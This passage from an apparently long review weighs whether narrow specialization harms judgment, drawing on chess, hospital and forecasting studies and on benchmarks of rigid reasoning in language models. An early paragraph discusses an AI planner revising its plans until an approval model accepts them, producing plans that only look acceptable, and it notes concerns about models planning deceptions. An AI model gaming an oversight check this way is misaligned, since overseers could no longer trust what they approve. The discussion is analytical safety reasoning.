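A transit planner with no model of passengers would struggle to manipulate them, but it might put a transfer point on a dark, deserted street without predicting that many people would stop traveling at night. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that explicit instructions usually leave out things people care about, the same problem as Russell's omitted variables. They don't see how to turn a vague request into a correct specification automatically without modeling people. They also doubt that anyone could describe the transit task without referring to people.

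The word "narrow" can be misleading. As Aguirre points out, driving is nominally a narrow task, and fairly small systems can do it fairly reliably. But driving reliably enough to be safe requires extensive knowledge of the world, for example that a child may follow a ball rolling into the road.

One reply is that humans could supply the knowledge of people by turning each problem into a precise task, which the system would solve without needing to know why anyone cared. This could work well for proving theorems, where the statement contains nearly everything that matters. It is much less convincing for public transit, because the people writing the specification would have to anticipate the dark street themselves. Kumar and Garrabrant also hope for ways to measure a system's side effects that do not depend on models of people, though they suspect that such measures make most sense for systems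 acting directly in the world, which probably need to model people anyway.

Drexler would put knowledge about people in a separate component. It would learn from news, fiction, law and philosophy to predict what humans approve of, and then check plans from other components. If it predicted that people would be concerned about a plan but couldn't predict whether they would approve, the system could refer the plan to a person. This check would stop a plan that openly proposed poisoning a river. But Drexler notes that such a predictor may miss consequences that nobody foresaw, so another component would first have to work out that the chemistry planner's wash water reaches the river.

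The separate component is also the kind of human model that Kumar and Garrabrant warn about. If developers let the planner revise its recipes until the approval model accepted them, they could get recipes that only look acceptable. Using the approval model only for a final check would reduce that risk, though developers who kept adjusting the planner after each rejection would bring some of it back.

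Aguirre thought the language models of early 2025 were in a "sweet spot", with enough common sense to avoid foolish moral mistakes but not enough ability to plan elaborate deceptions. On this view, broad knowledge is fairly safe as long as capability stays limited. But his hope that AI tools could be managed depended on their staying about as powerful as the best systems of that time, and developers have since built much stronger ones.

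## How well human specialists judge outside their field

Both arguments depend on how a specialist handles an unfamiliar case. Researchers have measured how chess players, doctors and political experts perform outside their specialties. The results differ, partly because the studies compared these specialists with different groups of people. Only some of those comparisons could show whether specialists had lost an ability.

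### Chess players in unfamiliar openings

Chess has an unusually precise measure of skill, the Elo rating, which rises when a player wins and falls when they lose. One standard deviation on this scale is 200 points, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent has a 75.8 percent chance of winning (Chassy and Gobet, *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, 2011). Strong players also specialize in particular openings, the first moves of a game, and each leads to its own kinds of position. Researchers can therefore find players who are equally strong but have studied different things.

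Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, compared two groups of chess players, ranging from candidate masters to grandmasters, who specialized in different openings. The players recalled positions from memory and looked for the best move in positions from their own opening, the other group's opening, and neutral positions that were hard to trace to any opening. Gobet, Johnston and colleagues report in *No level up!* (2014) that all but one player did best in their own opening, and the average gap between familiar and unfamiliar openings was about one standard deviation. Corbyn (2009), in *RAE's non-specialist gambit could have led to blunders, says study*, puts the number of players at 24 and adds that outside their specialty the grandmasters performed more like international masters, the title below theirs, which is a fall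 of more than 2,600 places in the rankings.

Each opening was familiar to one group and unfamiliar to the other. Both groups would have done worse on a harder set of positions, so the unfamiliar test was not simply harder.

The experiment doesn't show that specializing made anyone worse. Bilalić and colleagues describe the gap as a gain within the specialty, because players in their own opening performed like players one standard deviation above them in general skill, while Gobet and colleagues describe it as a drop outside the specialty. The results fit both descriptions, because the experiment had no scores from before the players specialized and no comparison group of equally talented players who had divided their study among many openings.

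What chess players learn about openings makes a gain the likelier explanation. Chassy and Gobet analyzed 76,562 games from 2008 to see how long players of different strengths followed established sequences of moves. They estimated that masters have memorized about 100,000 opening moves. Most of this knowledge is useful in only one situation, because each move answers a particular sequence and has no general application. A player who hasn't memorized the moves of an opening will do worse in it, even if studying another opening did no harm at all. (Memorized patterns can do harm in some positions, where, as Bilalić and colleagues found in 2008, a familiar solution blocks a better one.)

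In the other opening, the players also considered more moves than in their own, but looked less far ahead along each. This seems a sensible response to unfamiliar positions, but it didn't make up for the missing knowledge. Gobet and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier studies of medicine, political science and the design of experiments, where experts who couldn't use specific knowledge fell back on general rules of thumb and lost some of their advantage.

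The benefit of a favorite opening is harder to see outside the laboratory. In *Quantifying human performance in chess*, Chowdhary, Iacopini and Battiston (2023) examined 123 million online games and found that experts repeated their favorite openings more than beginners did. Yet experts were more likely than beginners to have a lower win rate with their favorite than with their second choice. An expert probably knows both openings well, and how often someone plays an opening is a poor measure of how well they have studied it, so this finding doesn't contradict the experiment. But it does suggest that specialists can be wrong about where their strengths lie.

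Bilalić's team thought the result might apply well beyond chess. They told Corbyn that reviewers in Britain's 2008 assessment of university research had probably struggled to judge papers outside their own specialties. They expected the effect to be, if anything, larger among academics, whose specialties differ more than chess openings do. But they were extrapolating from chess positions, which usually have a best move that a computer can find, to research assessment, where reviewers can disagree about a paper for reasons unrelated to specialist knowledge.

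### Doctors treating conditions outside their specialty

Hospitals allow a comparison that the chess experiment lacked, because some doctors remain generalists. American cardiologists train in internal medicine, as general internists do, before they specialize. When both treat pneumonia, the internists' results give a rough estimate of how the cardiologists would have done without specializing.

Weingarten, Lloyd and colleagues (2002), in *Do subspecialists working outside of their specialty provide less efficient and lower-quality care*, studied 5,112 admissions under 301 physicians at six hospitals around Cleveland, Ohio. The patients had pneumonia, heart attacks, heart failure or bleeding in the upper digestive tract. Subspecialists working outside their subspecialty treated a quarter of them. After an adjustment for the severity of illness, patients stayed longer under these doctors for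 three of the four conditions:

| Condition | Extra stay compared with subspecialists in their own field | Extra stay compared with general internists |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 23% | 16% |
| Upper digestive bleeding | 22% | 15% |
| Pneumonia | 14% | 18% |

Patients were also somewhat more likely to die in hospital under a subspecialist working outside their field than under one working inside it (odds ratio 1.46). If 5 percent of patients died under the right subspecialist, this ratio would mean that about 7 percent died under the wrong one. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Like the chess result, it suggests that the right specialist helps, but it isn't evidence that a cardiologist treats pneumonia worse than a general internist does, because the comparison didn't include general internists.

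The second column of the table shows that the subspecialists did worse than doctors who had never specialized. Their general skills may have faded, but their patients may also have differed, since Weingarten's team used hospital admissions and did not assign patients to doctors at random. A cardiologist might be treating someone's pneumonia because that person was already a heart patient. Such a patient might stay longer under any doctor, and adjusting for severity can only account for what the hospital measured. Length of stay is also an uncertain measure of judgment, because a doctor may keep a patient two more days out of indecision or because the patient isn't ready to go home.

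Later studies found smaller differences. *General Internists Versus Specialists as Attendings for General Internal Medicine Inpatients* (Bai, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) followed 3,782 patients on the general wards of a hospital in Kingston, Ontario. The median stay was about nine hours shorter under general internists than under specialists (4.89 days versus 5.25). When Bai's team matched similar patients, the difference was about ten hours, and 7 percent of patients died in each group. However, some specialists were treating patients in their own field, since six of the 25 were lung specialists and chronic lung disease was the most common of the listed diagnoses. This may have made the specialists look better than they would have on unfamiliar cases alone.

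The general internists in Kingston had also spent a median of 11 weeks on these wards that year, compared with 4 for the specialists. Bai and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the wards helped them arrange tests, consultations and discharges faster. If so, a specialist could take longer simply because they didn't know whom to call. But the internists' patients left hospital at a rate 14 percent higher than the specialists' patients, and the difference was still 11 percent after adjusting for weeks on the wards and other characteristics of the doctors.

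An earlier study by Parekh had found shorter hospital stays under general internists than under endocrinologists and rheumatologists. He also emphasized experience with general patients, but added in Today's Hospitalist's *A look at how specialty can affect physician performance* that he could not rule out "an independent negative effect" of being a specialist. Such an effect would be closer to a real loss of ability, but his study included few subspecialists.

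*Relevant vs non-relevant subspecialist for patients hospitalised in internal medicine* covers 11,059 admissions at a small Norwegian hospital and finds no significant difference in deaths, readmissions or length of stay between patients with the right subspecialist and patients with the wrong one. This is limited evidence that the two groups fared equally well, because there were only 281 deaths. The odds ratio for death was 0.71 in favor of the right subspecialist, with plausible values from 0.48 to 1.04, so the benefit could be large or negligible. That ratio is equivalent to 1.41 against the wrong subspecialist, almost exactly what Weingarten's team found.

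The Norwegian records also didn't show which consultant had treated which patient. Only two consultants worked there in any week, and staff usually gave a patient to the one who knew more about the main complaint, so the researchers assumed that the better-qualified doctor was in charge. Any mistakes in that assumption would tend to hide a real difference. The researchers also suggest another explanation for their result. Consultants in a small hospital may become skilled at general work because they must cover the emergency room, the wards and the clinics. If they are right, a doctor can specialize without losing breadth by continuing to practice outside the specialty. The study can't test this because it has no separate group of generalists.

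### Political experts and their forecasts

In political forecasting, specialist knowledge made little difference. In the mid-1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts to predict political and economic events, and he eventually collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 of them, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book about the project, that the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing support, keeping it or gaining more.

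Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Someone can achieve this by staying close to the average on every question, so Tetlock also measured discrimination, which is higher when forecasters give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't.

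The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, but their forecasts were barely better than giving each outcome an equal chance. They were no more accurate inside their own field than outside it. CXO Advisory's summary of the book reports that experts did about as well as "dilettantes", who were still sophisticated professionals, and that undergraduates did far worse than either. General knowledge of politics therefore seems to help, while specialist knowledge adds little more.

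The specialists' judgment was not noticeably better inside their specialty than outside it. Collins reports that knowledge of a subject raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. According to CXO Advisory, specialists overestimated the chances of rare events by more than dilettantes did. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when the experts were 90 percent confident that something would happen, it happened about 70 percent of the time.

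The test may have been unfair to specialists. Collins recounts the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questions were hard and offered only plausible answers. An expert on a country's economy knows that its output won't grow a millionfold next year, but the experts got no credit for such knowledge. They also had little at stake in the survey. Still, the events were partly predictable, since even a rule that recent trends would continue beat the experts, and statistical models beat them by much more.

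Forecasting is also only one part of judgment. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are very good at asking insightful questions, imagining possible futures and outlining options. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, he said it was a "somewhat dangerous misreading" to cite his book as a reason to ignore experts on the consequences of Brexit.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

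The experts' style of thinking did predict their accuracy. Tetlock borrowed the terms "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. A hedgehog has one big idea, such as faith in free markets, and applies it everywhere. A fox combines many smaller ideas, distrusts grand theories and changes its mind more easily. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination.

Part of the difference between foxes and hedgehogs was how they responded to surprises. Tetlock calculated how much each expert should have revised their beliefs, given the odds they had stated beforehand. According to Collins, foxes made about 59 percent of that revision and hedgehogs 19 percent. For example, if an unexpected election result should have lowered someone's confidence in a theory from 80 to 50 percent, a typical fox would have ended near 62 percent and a typical hedgehog near 74.

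Tetlock found that accuracy varied with how experts thought and not with whether the question fell inside their field, which suggests that how people use their knowledge matters more than how widely it ranges. A fox can be a specialist who has studied one country for 30 years and considers its history, economy and generals before answering, while a hedgehog can derive opinions about every country from one theory. CXO Advisory adds that people who forecast well also did so outside their own areas. But Tetlock compared people who already thought differently, so foxes may have been more accurate because they had also read more widely or differed in some other way.

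Openness to many possibilities can also go too far. In one exercise, Tetlock asked experts to estimate the probabilities of detailed scenarios in which Canada did or did not break up, involving elections, a referendum and the economy. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 across the experts and 2.09 among the foxes, who found too many of the scenarios believable. After the foxes had adjusted their answers to total 1, their accuracy had fallen to the level of the hedgehogs.

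The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, and more accurate than 95 percent of individual hedgehogs. Their theories led them to different extremes, so many of their errors canceled out. This gives some support to Drexler's idea of having several systems check each other.

### What carries over from one skill to another

Psychologists have been testing for longer whether training in one task changes performance at another. Much of this research is more informative than comparing specialists, because the researchers tested people before and after they trained.

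Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had people practice marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*. Before and after this practice, they also did other tasks, such as marking misspelled words or words with other pairs of letters. They improved less on these tasks than on the one they had practiced, especially in accuracy. Among these other tasks, accuracy improved most on those that shared a letter with the practiced one. Thorndike and Woodworth attributed this to "identical elements", meaning that practice on one task carries over to another to the extent that the two share components. Gobet and colleagues give the example of a pianist, who can use music theory to understand a violin concerto but cannot play it without much more training.

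In some of the 1901 results, people seemed to get worse at tasks they hadn't practiced. One person practiced marking verbs for about 250 minutes and cut their errors from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, the same person's errors rose from 15 to 50, although their speed barely changed. Another person's errors on an untrained task rose from 7 to 33 as their time fell from 778 to 516 seconds. They may have been trading accuracy for speed. But eight people who received no training between the tests also missed more words the second time. The pages also varied in difficulty, and Thorndike and Woodworth warned against taking individual records too seriously.

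Modern research covers far more people. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses of working memory training, video game playing, and music and chess instruction, with a total of 332 samples and 21,968 participants. The researchers measured how much more the trained groups improved than the control groups, in standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, an extra gain of 3 points would count as 0.2.

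After corrections for unpublished studies and placebo effects, memory training had an effect of about 0.2 on other memory tasks (near transfer), and the effect of all the training programs on dissimilar abilities such as reasoning (far transfer) was zero. Gobet and Sala conclude in *Cognitive training* that far transfer is null overall and hardly varies between types of training. Chess players seem to fit this pattern. According to Gobet and colleagues, players' skill at planning doesn't carry over to the Tower of London, a planning puzzle, and their memory for chess positions doesn't extend to memory for shapes.

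*Near and far transfer: Is music special?* disputes these conclusions. It reanalyzes Sala and Gobet's data on musical training, finds a significant positive effect, and argues that they did not consistently separate near from far transfer. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, object to summarizing far transfer in a single number. They classify transfer along nine dimensions, including the field of knowledge, the physical setting and the time since training. For example, a doctor might apply a lesson about infections in another ward a day later, or to a computer virus ten years later. Both are transfer, but they differ too much for an average to describe either one.

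An average of zero also means that people who trained did no worse than the control groups. If intensive practice commonly damaged other abilities, the average should have been negative. However, Sala and colleagues were looking for benefits, and their corrections were poorly suited to detecting small harms. They switched methods when the usual corrections gave strongly negative estimates, and they generally chose the estimate closest to zero when the first test found no clear effect. The uncorrected effects were still small or null, with no sign of general damage. The more serious limitation is that a course of memory exercises is a far milder form of specialization than a medical career.

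### How much is missing gain and how much is loss

In the chess experiment, the players' weaker knowledge of the other opening can explain the whole gap of one standard deviation. Nothing suggests that they had ever known that opening better. The forecasting results show little gap to explain, because specialist knowledge brought almost no gain in accuracy even within the specialty. Tetlock's experts did have misplaced confidence, but they had it inside their specialties too.

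Only the hospital studies give a reason to suspect that specialists lost ability, since the subspecialists had probably once been about as good at general medicine as the internists who later outperformed them. The subspecialists' patients stayed 15 to 18 percent longer in Cleveland and 7 to 9 percent longer in Kingston. Lost ability could explain some of that, but so could differences between patients, unfamiliar ward routines, and the general experience that internists kept gaining after the subspecialists had narrowed. That last explanation is another case of specialists missing a gain rather than losing ability. A cardiologist may remember everything they knew about pneumonia at 30 and still do worse at 50 than a colleague who has treated it every week since.

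To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test doctors on general medicine at the end of their general training and again after ten years of specialist practice, then compare the change with that in doctors who did not specialize. None of these hospital studies did this. Even if one had found a clear decline, the result might not apply to AI models, because a cardiologist's general skills may fade from lack of use, while fine-tuning directly changes the parameters that a model's other abilities depend on.

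## Whether expertise makes thinking rigid in people and in models

A specialist can also make mistakes despite having the relevant knowledge. A cardiologist who knows how pneumonia presents may still not think of it, because the symptoms resemble those of heart failure, which comes to mind first. Psychologists have studied this kind of rigidity since the 1930s, and researchers have more recently looked for it in language models, often using medical questions.

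### Candles, water jars and baseball

Karl Duncker, a German psychologist, gave people a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to fix the candle to a wall so that it could burn. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. People find this harder when they are given the box full of tacks than when they are given it empty, because a full box looks like a container rather than a shelf. Duncker called this failure to see an object's other uses functional fixedness. This fixedness doesn't require special expertise, since everyone knows that boxes hold things.

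In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins showed that a few minutes of practice can have a similar effect. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes one of his problems, which was to measure out 100 units of water using jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off 21 units to leave 106, and pour off 3 units twice. After several problems of this type, Luchins gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The practiced method works, because 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does 23 − 3. Many people kept using the long method. This is the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution blocks a better one.

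Luchins also set a problem that the long method could not solve. For example, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, the long method gives 42, while 28 − 3 gives the answer. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that 64 percent of people who had practiced the long method failed such a problem, compared with 5 percent of people who had not.

Jennifer Wiley (1998) studied knowledge that people had built up over years rather than over five practice problems. Her test asked for one word that goes with three others, such as "glass" for "plate", "broken" and "shot". Someone who follows baseball may think of "home plate" and get stuck on "home". People who knew more about baseball did worse on misleading items like this than people who knew less. When researchers changed the deep structure of bridge, experts' play also suffered more than novices' did,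 although the experts still played better overall.

Bilalić and colleagues object that baseball fans are not experts in word association, that bridge with new rules is a new game, and that these studies therefore don't show that experts are inflexible in their own field. The objection is fair, but it makes the studies more relevant to judgment outside a field. The baseball result is a case of harmful transfer, although the harm appeared on items that Wiley designed to provoke it. Some results of this kind have also failed to replicate. One study found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the water level in a tilted glass, but a more controlled replication found that people with such experience were better.

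### Chess experts and a familiar checkmate

Bilalić's team tested experts inside their own field by showing chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that young players learn early. The other took only three moves but was less familiar. The team asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. Players who missed the three-move mate then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. A group of weaker club players saw only this altered position.

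| Players | Found the short mate with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A club players | not tested | 63% |
| Class B club players | not tested | 13% |
| Class C club players | not tested | 0% |

The masters, distracted by the familiar mate, did about as well as undistracted Class B players, who are three standard deviations weaker. The gap was the same size in a second experiment, where the positions were more ordinary and players were simply asked to find the best move. Playing outside a favorite opening lowered players' performance by about one standard deviation. But the researchers chose the positions behind the figure of three to mislead people, so it doesn't mean that masters play whole games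 at a Class B level.

Every player found the short mate once the bishop had moved, so they still had the knowledge they needed, but the familiar answer had kept them from using it.

Stronger players were less affected. All six grandmasters found the short mate, while none of the 11 candidate masters did. The candidate masters all solved an easier problem whose familiar answer misled more than half of the Class C players. In a third experiment, 12 specialists in one opening had to return to a plan they had just correctly rejected, because another small change had made it good again. Four of the five grandmasters managed this, and none of the other seven players did. The groups are small, but the pattern is consistent. Bilalić and colleagues argue that the strongest players know the rarer solution well enough to recall it in the few seconds they spend double-checking the obvious one.

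Experts were also poor at predicting this failure. The team showed both mates to 12 other strong players and asked how many people would find the shorter one. They guessed that 74 percent of masters and 59 percent of candidate masters would find it, but 18 percent of masters and no candidate masters did.

### What the players looked at

The players who missed the short mate said they had looked for something better. To check, Bilalić and McLeod recorded the eye movements of five expert players with an infrared camera. The players' eyes stayed on the squares involved in the smothered mate, even while they believed they were searching for alternatives. After an average of 37 seconds, all five insisted there was no faster win. When the researchers said there had been one, one player replied that it must have been a different position.

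Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, conclude that the first idea to come to mind directs attention towards information that fits it and away from information that doesn't. They propose that the same mechanism causes many other biases, including errors of perception and memory, but this claim is much broader than chess players' eye movements can establish.

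Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 novices on positions where a better move than the familiar one was available. In one position, the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. Those players kept looking at the same corner of the board, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere. In three other positions the familiar move was a blunder, and all of the experts and most of the novices avoided it. A familiar answer therefore seems hardest to escape when it is good enough that nothing obviously goes wrong. A doctor whose usual diagnosis explains most of a patient's symptoms faces a similar difficulty.

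### Entrenchment and how to avoid it

In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, the management scholar Erik Dane (2010) offers a more general theory of why experts become rigid. He defines cognitive entrenchment as a high level of stability in a person's domain schemas, the structures in which people organize what they know about a field. According to *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* (Trinh, 2019), schemas become larger, more detailed, more accurate and more closely connected as people learn, and years of use make them stable. The same process therefore produces both expertise and rigidity. In experiments that Trinh cites, a new tax rule interfered with the reasoning of experienced tax practitioners, while students learned it quickly and improved.

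Dane argues that experts can avoid becoming entrenched if conditions in their field keep changing, which forces them to revise what they know, or if they spend more time on tasks outside the field. Tournament chess may be such a changing field, since opponents prepare surprises, and this would help explain why the strongest players were the least rigid.

The advice about outside tasks supports part of the argument for breadth, because it implies that wide experience protects an expert's judgment even inside the specialty. The Norwegian consultants who kept doing general hospital work alongside their specialties would be a good group to study, but nobody measured their flexibility.

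There is little evidence for either remedy. Trinh wrote in 2019 that no study had tested them or measured entrenchment in organizations. Her small study of healthcare professionals points to a different cause of rigidity, the pressure on experts to keep proving their competence. Experts with little humility were less flexible under this pressure, while those who described themselves as humble seemed more flexible to others as their expertise grew. If she is right, some of what looks like rigid thinking is fear of looking incompetent.

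### Medical questions with a tempting wrong answer

Pretraining makes language models better at predicting what usually comes next, which gives them an obvious source of familiar answers. *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, February 2025) introduced a test of whether this makes them rigid. The test, called the Medical Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (M-ARC), has 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The questions combine a cue that normally calls for a standard response with a detail that makes that response wrong.

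In one question, a lethargic patient takes blood thinners and has an invented syndrome that leaves him with no brain. Lethargy in someone on blood thinners often suggests bleeding in the brain, and OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended treatment to reverse the drugs. This patient could not have had such a bleed, so the right answer was to obtain more history. In another question, a man who has lived his whole life on a space station appears to be asleep and has low blood pressure. GPT-4o chose a drug to raise the pressure, but the best first step was to try to wake him.

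Five physicians averaged 66 percent. The best models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, scored 50 and 48 percent, and several models did no better than guessing. The models were also overconfident. Kim's team measured this by asking each question 15 times with trivial changes and comparing the consistency of the answers with their accuracy.

Kim's team limited the questions to what a new medical graduate should know, so that mistakes would reflect inflexible reasoning rather than ignorance. Some mistakes may not have been Einstellung effects, however. In a question about a boy with no usable arm, o1 recommended measuring his blood pressure on his forehead, which is impossible. Rechecking a doubtful reading is a familiar habit, but o1 made up the forehead measurement. In the November 2025 journal version, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they had not formally validated M-ARC as a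 measure of the effect, and that real doctors are unlikely to meet such cases.

Several members of the same team repeated the test on newer reasoning models, which work through a long series of written steps before they answer, and published the results in January 2026 as *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75 percent. Neither it nor Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 Fast differed significantly from the physicians. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians had missed, the best five models were reliably right on 55 to 70 percent, while the physicians averaged 36 percent.

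That last comparison favors the models, because the researchers chose those 20 questions based on the physicians' mistakes. With only five physicians, the true average for such doctors could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 75 percent. The questions had been public since February 2025, so some newer models may have been trained on them. Even so, the best score rose by about 25 points in under a year, which makes it hard to argue that this kind of rigidity is permanent in language models.

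### Pairs of nearly identical patients

A larger test, *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), gave a less encouraging result. It used 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. Each pair has an original description and an altered one, which keeps most of the details but replaces the findings that distinguish the original disease from a similar one, so the correct diagnosis changes. In an invented example, the original patient has a cough, a fever and aching muscles, which suggest flu. The altered description replaces the aches with a sharp pain on one side of the chest and rust-colored phlegm, which suggest pneumonia.

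A model falls into the trap if it diagnoses the original case correctly and then gives the same diagnosis for the altered one. Out of every 100 pairs, GPT-5 got about 54 of the original cases right. On the altered versions of those 54, it repeated the old diagnosis 28 times, found the new one 16 times and named some other disease 10 times. Its trap rate was therefore 28 out of 54, or 52 percent. These are the results for seven of the models:

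| Model | Original case right | Both cases right | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 16% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 11% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 12% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 12% | 43% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 41% | 12% | 54% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45% | 7% | 66% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 15% | 3% | 37% |

Chen and colleagues argue that more capable models form stronger expectations and so are more likely to overlook contrary evidence. Their results support this only weakly. GPT-5 had a fairly high trap rate, but it also solved more complete pairs than any other model tested on its own. Lingshu-7B had the lowest trap rate of the models in the table, but this is little evidence of flexibility, because the rate was low only because the model usually named a third disease when it got an altered case wrong.

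Language models wrote the cases, and a committee of three models, including GPT-5, checked them. A pair went into the test only if at least two of the three agreed that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. GPT-5 therefore probably accepted many of the diagnoses it later failed to reach on its own. Four physicians also reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96 percent.

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the physicians on M-ARC but had a trap rate of 61 percent on MedEinst, so the choice of models can't explain the whole contrast. The tests also differ. In M-ARC, the crucial detail often rules out the familiar answer, as a missing brain rules out a brain bleed, and an attentive reader with basic medical knowledge can notice it. In MedEinst, the crucial details are ordinary symptoms, and a correct diagnosis requires knowing how much each one counts for or against two similar diseases. About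 half of the M-ARC questions also let the model ask for more information, while MedEinst requires a diagnosis. Strong reasoning models may be good at rejecting a familiar answer when a detail rules it out, but still be poor at weighing modest evidence against a common pattern.

The jar and chess experiments were convincing because they also tested the same problem with the familiar answer removed. Neither test here has this control. A correct answer to the original case in MedEinst shows that the model can recognize the original disease, but not that it can recognize the signs of the other one. Some of the trapped answers may therefore come from a lack of knowledge rather than from rigidity.

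### Specialization or common patterns

Most of the models in these tests are general ones. GPT-5 learned from an enormous range of text, so narrow medical training can't be why it misdiagnoses altered cases. A more likely reason is that the usual patterns are much more common in text than the exceptions. For example, far more texts connect blood thinners with bleeding in the brain than mention patients who have no brain. This counts against the argument that breadth protects judgment, because a broad collection of text also contains common patterns, and a model can become rigid about those.

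Medical specialization might still add to the rigidity, but neither test compares medical models with their general base models in a way that settles the question. Kim and colleagues report that the medical models Medalpaca and Meditron3 scored close to zero on M-ARC, which they attribute to tangential reasoning. Guessing would have scored nearly 20 percent, so the models were probably failing to give usable answers at all. That failure is a change in behavior that reveals little about rigidity.

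MedEinst covers five medical models and ten general ones, with average trap rates of 51 and 48 percent. It doesn't include Gemma 3, the base of MedGemma. Baichuan-M2-32B does stand out, with a trap rate of 66 percent compared with 43 and 45 percent for two general models of the same size, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. Medical training that strengthened the usual links between symptoms and diseases could produce this pattern, but models of the same size can differ in many other ways. (Some models also neglect images after medical fine-tuning, though that may be a loss of general competence and not a familiar answer blocking a better one.)

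The evidence is more direct for another kind of further training, the kind that produces reasoning models. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer applied. In one puzzle, breeding rabbits normally multiply according to the Fibonacci sequence, but the altered version made the rabbits permanently infertile. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and worked out the usual sequence.

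Jang's team concludes that reasoning models are more rigid than their ordinary counterparts, but the largest drops came from single models that can switch long reasoning on and off. Qwen3-32B's score on the puzzles fell from 68 to 37 percent when it reasoned at length, which shows an effect of long reasoning rather than different training. Results were mixed for pairs of models that had been trained differently. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 51 percent and its general model V3 scored 54, while QwQ-32B beat its general counterpart by 38 to 30. R1's disadvantage grew to 14 points when Jang's team counted only the attempts in which the model seemed to have understood the altered condition.

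Reasoning helped on M-ARC but hurt on these puzzles, possibly because models do well on M-ARC by noticing a contradiction and on the puzzles by accepting a strange but simple statement. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to explain the strange statement away, and Jang and colleagues found that the models often did so by assuming a typing error. That assumption would sometimes be correct in everyday use.

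### How far the comparison with people goes

In both people and models, a familiar answer can displace a better one they could have found, and confidence is a poor sign of when this has happened. The mistakes also happen in somewhat similar ways. Chen and colleagues found that in more than a third of GPT-5's errors on MedEinst, the model completely ignored the key symptoms, much as the chess players ignored the squares that mattered. But in the rest of its errors, the model mentioned the symptoms and still drew the wrong conclusion, so inattention explains only some of the errors.

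The causes are different, though. The chess players were rigid about what they had studied intensively, while the general models were rigid about what is common in their data. Trinh's explanation, that experts are protecting their reputations, has no clear equivalent in a model. Dane's remedies don't transfer easily either. A general model has already been trained on far more material from outside medicine than any doctor has seen. A changing environment helps people because they keep learning from their work. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so a surprising case has no lasting effect on the model unless developers train it again.

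Developers can control how a model works through a case more directly than anyone could control the chess players' attention. Telling the players to find the shortest win was not enough, because they believed they were already looking for it. Chen and colleagues made Qwen3-32B list the patient's findings before diagnosing, compare them with each candidate disease, and note any expected findings that were missing. Its trap rate fell from 43 to 38 percent, and the share of complete pairs it solved rose from 12 to 20 percent. The system also looked up medical literature, which may account for some of the improvement.

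## What narrow training costs a model in general competence

The hospital studies did not test the same doctors before and after they specialized. Researchers can do this with a language model by asking it the same questions before and after narrow training and comparing the answers one by one. Most of these comparisons show modest losses and a few show very large ones, but some of the largest losses are partly due to models not answering in the expected format.

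### Counting lost answers

Most studies compare a model's average scores before and after training. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, object that pieces of knowledge are not interchangeable, since knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They separately measure forgetting, the share of questions that a model answers correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, and backward transfer, the share that goes from wrong to right.

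Suppose a general model takes a test of 100 questions, each with four options, before and after medical training. These results are invented:

| Subject | Right before | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (50 questions) | 38 | 13 | 1 | 26 |
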